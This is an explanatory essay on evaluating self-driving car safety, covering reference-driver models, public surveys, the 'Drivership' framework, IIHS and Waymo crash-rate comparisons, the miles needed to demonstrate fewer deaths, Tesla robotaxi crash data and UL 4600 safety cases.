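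An overcautious reference driver can cause problems too. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the agent's lane and two seconds later suddenly cuts in. The Fuzzy Safety Model might slow down at the first drift and so avoid a crash that even a careful human could not have prevented. A developer whose agent failed this test might then make it brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts slightly, which would make the ride uncomfortable and disturb the traffic behind.

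Waymo has built a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired human with eyes always on the conflict). According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the model starts to respond when events violate the driver's expectations. It reacts quickly if the car ahead brakes hard without warning, and more slowly if a danger develops gradually. Waymo says that no human driver is this consistently attentive.

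In 2022, Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with either its own software or NIEON, its reference driver, in place of the driver who had to respond. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Both percentages are exact eighths, which suggests a small sample. If there were 16 crashes, the difference would be two collisions. Waymo also designed the software, the reference driver and the simulation, so independent researchers would need to repeat the test before a regulator relied on it.

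Waymo also uses NIEON to judge new versions of its software, so its agents may have been optimised to beat NIEON. The formulas for the fixed-delay model and the Fuzzy Safety Model are public, so developers could tune agents to match those models too.

### Asking the public

A previous UK government proposed holding automated cars to the standard of a careful and competent driver. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a higher standard, but others doubted that automated cars could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions, so we can't assume that everyone who opposed the proposal wanted a stricter one. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not reflect public opinion.

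The Department for Transport later commissioned six workshops in three places to find out how people understood the standard. Participants moderately supported it, and were more willing to accept it once they knew it was higher than the standard of an average driver. Many found the phrase ambiguous and described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Asking people only for a percentage reduction in crashes could miss much of what these participants wanted.

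*Automated vehicles* also cites a DG Cities report, which found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. Yet many people in its survey didn't treat safety as a priority. Higher support for a safer car doesn't show that people would reject one that was only as safe as a careful driver.

Another difficulty with comparisons to other drivers is that many people think they drive better than average. To them, an automated car that matches the average may seem like a step down. People may rate themselves highly partly because they have different ideas of good driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite research in which people described good driving in terms of how they themselves drive. A driver who values smoothness and one who values quick decisions could both sincerely claim to be above average.

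Even a perfect survey of preferences wouldn't settle policy, because a stricter standard can delay the benefits of automated cars. Suppose cars that meet a lower standard would prevent 100 injuries a year, and cars that meet a higher one would prevent 120 but arrive two years later. Waiting for the higher standard would mean 200 more injuries in those two years, and the safer cars would need another ten years to make up for them. But a serious crash under the lower standard might turn the public against automated cars and delay them even longer. Surveys can help estimate that reaction, but people have to answer before they have lived with the cars.

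### Good driving beyond avoiding crashes

An agent could pass stopped school buses a hundred times while children were getting off and still have a crash count of zero, but few parents would call it safe. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use the term "Drivership" for driving that meets what society expects of road users, whether the driver is a human or a machine.

Drivership includes behaviour that directly affects the chance of injury and behaviour that is mainly a matter of social custom, such as not cutting in front of people. Safety takes priority, so a safe driver can meet the standard despite being discourteous. A driver who waves a pedestrian into the path of another car fails it, even though the gesture is courteous.

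The paper distinguishes between what people expect drivers to do and what they believe drivers ought to do. People expect others to speed because they see it every day, but generally agree that drivers should keep to a safe speed. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base Drivership on what people believe drivers ought to do, as long as most people share the belief and a car can physically do what it requires. A passenger car takes about 40 metres on average to stop from 60 mph (97 km/h), and even a record-setting sports car needed 26 metres, so it would be unreasonable to expect a car to stop in 23 metres.

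Some driving behaviour could improve traffic, but people don't yet generally expect it. For instance, drivers usually think they should pull onto the shoulder after a minor collision on a motorway. If both cars still work, taking the next exit may be safer and hold up fewer people. An automated fleet could do this consistently and perhaps change what people expect of human drivers.

Goodhart's law applies to these expectations too. If insurers charge more for each hard stop, drivers may hesitate to brake hard when a child runs into the road. An agent might also hesitate if its score falls after every hard stop. The evaluator should therefore check whether each stop prevented a collision and whether the agent could have slowed down earlier.

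Drivership is a framework for discussing good driving, but it doesn't provide a score or a rule for weighing one group's expectations against another's. These gaps matter most for questions without a settled answer, such as how long a car may hold up traffic while a nervous pedestrian decides whether to cross. Waymo also has an interest in how regulators define good driving, which is a reason to check its proposals but not to dismiss them.

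### What to combine and what to require

A single score suits things that people are willing to trade against each other, such as travel time, comfort and small delays to other traffic. But different groups may weight these things differently. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 for its passengers' experience and 0.6 for consideration for others, while agent B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If passengers' experience makes up 70% of the total, A leads by 0.81 to 0.76. If it makes up 30%, B leads by 0.84 to 0.69. Publishing both totals shows that the choice depends on whose interests count more.

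Other requirements should stay outside the score, because a smooth ride can't make up for driving past a stopped school bus. The evaluator can set separate minimum standards for avoiding serious traffic violations and crashes that a careful driver would prevent, responding to emergency vehicles, and staying within the conditions the car was designed for. Each group of road users also needs its own limit on risk, so that safer travel for car occupants can't offset more injuries to cyclists.

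A minimum requirement can allow some failures. In a simulated scene, the evaluator can require the agent to avoid every crash that a well-validated reference driver avoids, as Olleja and colleagues recommend. For failures that occur at random, a maximum rate is more realistic. If an agent passes all of 3,000 independent school-bus tests, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that its failure rate under those test conditions is below 1 in 1,000.

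Blocking traffic should lower a car's score or fail it outright, depending on the harm. A few seconds of unnecessary waiting can lower the score slightly, since it delays other drivers only a little. A car that stops in front of an ambulance and stays there should fail, even if it has never hit another vehicle.

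## Using road crash records as the final check

An agent that passes every test may still crash more often than people do once it drives among them. Evaluators can check this directly by dividing its crashes by the miles it has driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers. They don't need to know anything about the software to do this.

### What has to match

The robotaxi and human crash rates have to come from similar driving. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, found that human drivers had 4.63 police-reported crashes per million miles around Phoenix and 2.40 around San Francisco. A robotaxi company in San Francisco would therefore look much safer if it were compared with Phoenix drivers instead of local ones. Reporting rules may explain part of the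 gap, because Arizona's damage threshold for police-reported crashes is $300 and California's is $1,000.

Road type also affects the comparison. In the study's areas, 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time. Teoh and colleagues therefore removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures.

Companies also report far more minor crashes than people do. A federal order has required them to report crashes of automated cars since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered any physical contact. Scraping the car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Human drivers don't report over half of their crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

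Evaluators also have to use the same unit for human drivers and self-driving cars. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet has done as well as these drivers, but it looks twice as bad if the human figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Waymo, which gives this example, puts the US figures for 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

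### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or there had been no real crash, and two more because the descriptions were missing.

For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors. The answer was always yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They counted the 80 crashes marked "yes" and the 79 marked "maybe", which together make up 22% of the 736.

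That percentage covers all companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Its cars had 64 of the counted crashes while driverless, in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06 per million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had

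$$4.06 \times 49.96 = 203 \text{ crashes}$$

so they had 68% fewer than expected. Chance affects a count of 64, and if crashes happen independently, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{64}{203} \times e^{\pm 1.96/\sqrt{64}} = 0.25 \text{ to } 0.40$$

The reduction is therefore probably between 60% and 75%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small count of 64 crashes, since the 900,000 crashes in the human data are enough to add almost none.

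The city results vary much more. The table gives the number of crashes that local human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 130.7 | 31 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 38.4 | 25 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 20.7 | 6 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2 | +4% |

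The Austin result is weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to almost four times as high, and one fewer crash would have turned the 4% increase into a 48% reduction. In San Francisco, the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, so the two are less comparable there.

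The expected crashes in the table add up to 192, not 203, because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than the human drivers did. Using 192 lowers the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

### How much depends on judgement

Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, of which the researchers excluded 308 as minor. Counting all 372 would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite ones would give a rate 88% below it. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 exclusions were wrong. That many errors seem unlikely, although the companies wrote the crash descriptions, which often lack detail.

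Teoh and colleagues also found that the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the rest, and took this as a sign that their count was generous. But these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement across all companies, more than the 159 they counted. For Waymo's driverless crashes, the same percentages give about 83 with police involvement, 59% fewer than expected. That figure could be too high, because police may pay unusual attention to a crashed robotaxi, but even 83 would put Waymo well below the human rate.

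The study found 14 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 74, a reduction of 81%. Another seven crashes were of unknown severity. If all seven caused injuries, and no human crash of unknown severity did, the reduction would still be 72%.

Some of this reduction has nothing to do with driving skill, because 31 of the 64 cars were empty and there were fewer people to hurt. Six of the empty cars were in crashes that caused injuries or had unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied cars. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes (66% fewer than expected) instead of 21. The public still benefits from fewer injuries, but the overall crash rate is probably a better guide to how well the agent drives.

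### Waymo's own later figures

Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in the same four cities and Atlanta. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages in that comparison.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
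| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The larger mileage helps most with rarer kinds of crash. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

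The close match between Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes and the 81% from IIHS is partly a coincidence. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo's rate for its cars is higher partly because it includes minor injuries that people might not report. Its rate for human drivers is higher because Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Without that estimate, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

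The two studies aren't fully independent either. IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and two IIHS researchers had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such comparisons. But Waymo publishes its data for others to check, and police reports provide some outside evidence. Waymo classes an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists cases without a report as unknown, so the count of three could rise.

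Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Such braking is unlikely to explain most of the difference in crashes. Waymo says it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven cars, close to the 92% reduction compared with all cars.

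Both studies use the average human driver as the baseline, so they can't show that Waymo's agent matches a careful and competent one.

### How many miles would prove fewer deaths?

Fatal crashes are too rare for 50 million miles of driving to give a reliable comparison with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in their 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over the same distance. If Waymo's true rate were equal to the human one, there would still have been a 33% chance of no fatal crashes.

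The calculation behind this also shows how many miles would be enough. If fatal crashes happen at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, this chance has to be 5% or less:

$$e^{-\lambda n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a self-driving agent must drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below a benchmark of one fatal crash per 45 million miles. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles.

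Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. They used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Their mileage figure is about twice the one above, mainly because they counted deaths on all American roads, while IIHS counted every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on urban roads other than freeways.

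These distances seemed unattainable in 2016, but Waymo has now driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock required. That distance is enough only if there have been no fatal crashes, because the rule of three assumes none. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

Showing a small improvement takes much longer. If an agent's fatal crash rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need to drive about 6.5 billion miles, 24 times Waymo's total, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at the same level of confidence.

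### A weak comparison: Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It reported nine crashes between July and November, and Electrek estimated from a chart in Tesla's earnings report that the cars had driven about 500,000 miles. That is about one crash per 55,000 miles. TechSpot compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after adjusting for unreported crashes.

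The nine crashes can't be compared directly with the 2.5 that the adjusted human rate predicts, so they aren't clear evidence of worse driving. They include a collision with an animal, one with a fixed object in a car park and one while reversing at 6 mph. If only 22% of the nine were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, about two would remain. Human drivers in Austin would have had 1.7 over the same distance, so the difference would disappear.

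The human baseline of one crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, which counts a collision between two cars once. The right rate here is the one for crashed vehicles, which is about one per 300,000 miles before any adjustment.

Other differences make Tesla's agent look better than it is. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that human safety monitors accompanied the cars at launch, and they may have prevented crashes the software would have caused. The nine crashes are therefore weak evidence either way. Fortune (2026) reports 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, about the same rate.

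Tesla's claims about its cars without monitors need similar care. Tesla said in July that its unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means an injury crash, human drivers in Austin would have had a 58% chance of driving that far without one.

A newer claim is stronger. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with the help of AI, says that Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Human drivers in Austin would be expected to have about four injury crashes over that distance, with about a 1% chance of having none. But Tesla produced the figure itself, and its cars mostly keep to low-speed streets and car parks, where injuries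 are less likely.

AutoGuide also counts 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed of 1 mph just before the crash. Dividing these by the 3.11 million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because some of the crashes happened on trips with monitors aboard, which the mileage excludes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that a remote operator had taken control before the collision in at least five cases. Those crashes belong in the service's record, but they aren't evidence of how the agent drives.

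### What a crash record can't show

Crash records begin only once the cars are on the road, so if an agent is dangerous, people will be injured before the records show it.

A crash record also describes software that the company may have replaced. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and the 95% interval for the change runs from 62% lower to 18% higher, so a full year of driving wasn't enough to show whether the newer software was safer.

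Waymo combines crash data from all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. This makes sense for measuring the overall effect of its cars, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubles the injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and Waymo withdraws it after 10 million miles. The new version would cause about seven extra injury crashes, raising the total of 183 by 4%, which is probably too little for someone looking at the combined figures to notice.

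Crash counts can also understate the importance of rare failures. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say that this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian helped end both companies' programmes. Each adds only one to a crash count. Because every car in a fleet can run the same software, a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a citywide power cut, could also affect hundreds of cars at once.

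### Safety cases and performance indicators

Crash statistics come too late to inform the decision to release a system, so developers need other evidence first. Their main tool is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Waymo says it relies on its safety case and release criteria to decide whether software is safe enough, then uses crash data to check that process.

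UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. The developer has to identify hazards, argue that the system handles them and have the argument independently assessed. For example, the claim that a car is safe around cyclists might depend on claims that the car detects cyclists early enough, leaves them enough room and can still stop if a computer fails. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or a maximum crash rate.

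The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds. Suppose the safety case claims that the car comes within a metre of a cyclist in at most 1 in 10,000 passes. If it comes that close 12 times in the first 40,000 passes, instead of at most four, the claim is almost certainly false. The developer then has to investigate, although nobody has been hurt. Waiting for crashes would take far longer, since Waymo's cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists in 271 million miles.

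This indicator measures behaviour, but others require access to the system, such as how often the car detects a cyclist only when the cyclist is less than 20 metres away. Supporters of safety cases argue that behaviour alone can't provide enough evidence before release. Suppose two agents have driven a million test miles equally well, but only one has a backup computer for its brakes. If the main computer fails on average once every 10 million miles, there is a 90% chance that the tests never reveal the difference. An engineer can see it straight away by inspecting the two designs. Evaluators can also cause such a failure deliberately in a test, but they first have to know that the computer is there.

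The argument is convincing for hardware faults like this one but weaker for a large neural network, where inspection may not reveal how the car will respond to an unfamiliar scene, so behavioural tests remain necessary. The people who write a safety case may also overlook a hazard or choose thresholds they already meet. And an agent tuned to the indicator could avoid every close pass by never overtaking a cyclist.

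Developers can make a safety case easier to check by stating in advance how often they expect the car to crash. If they predict 10 injury crashes in the first 10 million miles and there are 20, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They would then have to find out which claim in the safety case was wrong, even if human drivers would have crashed more often.
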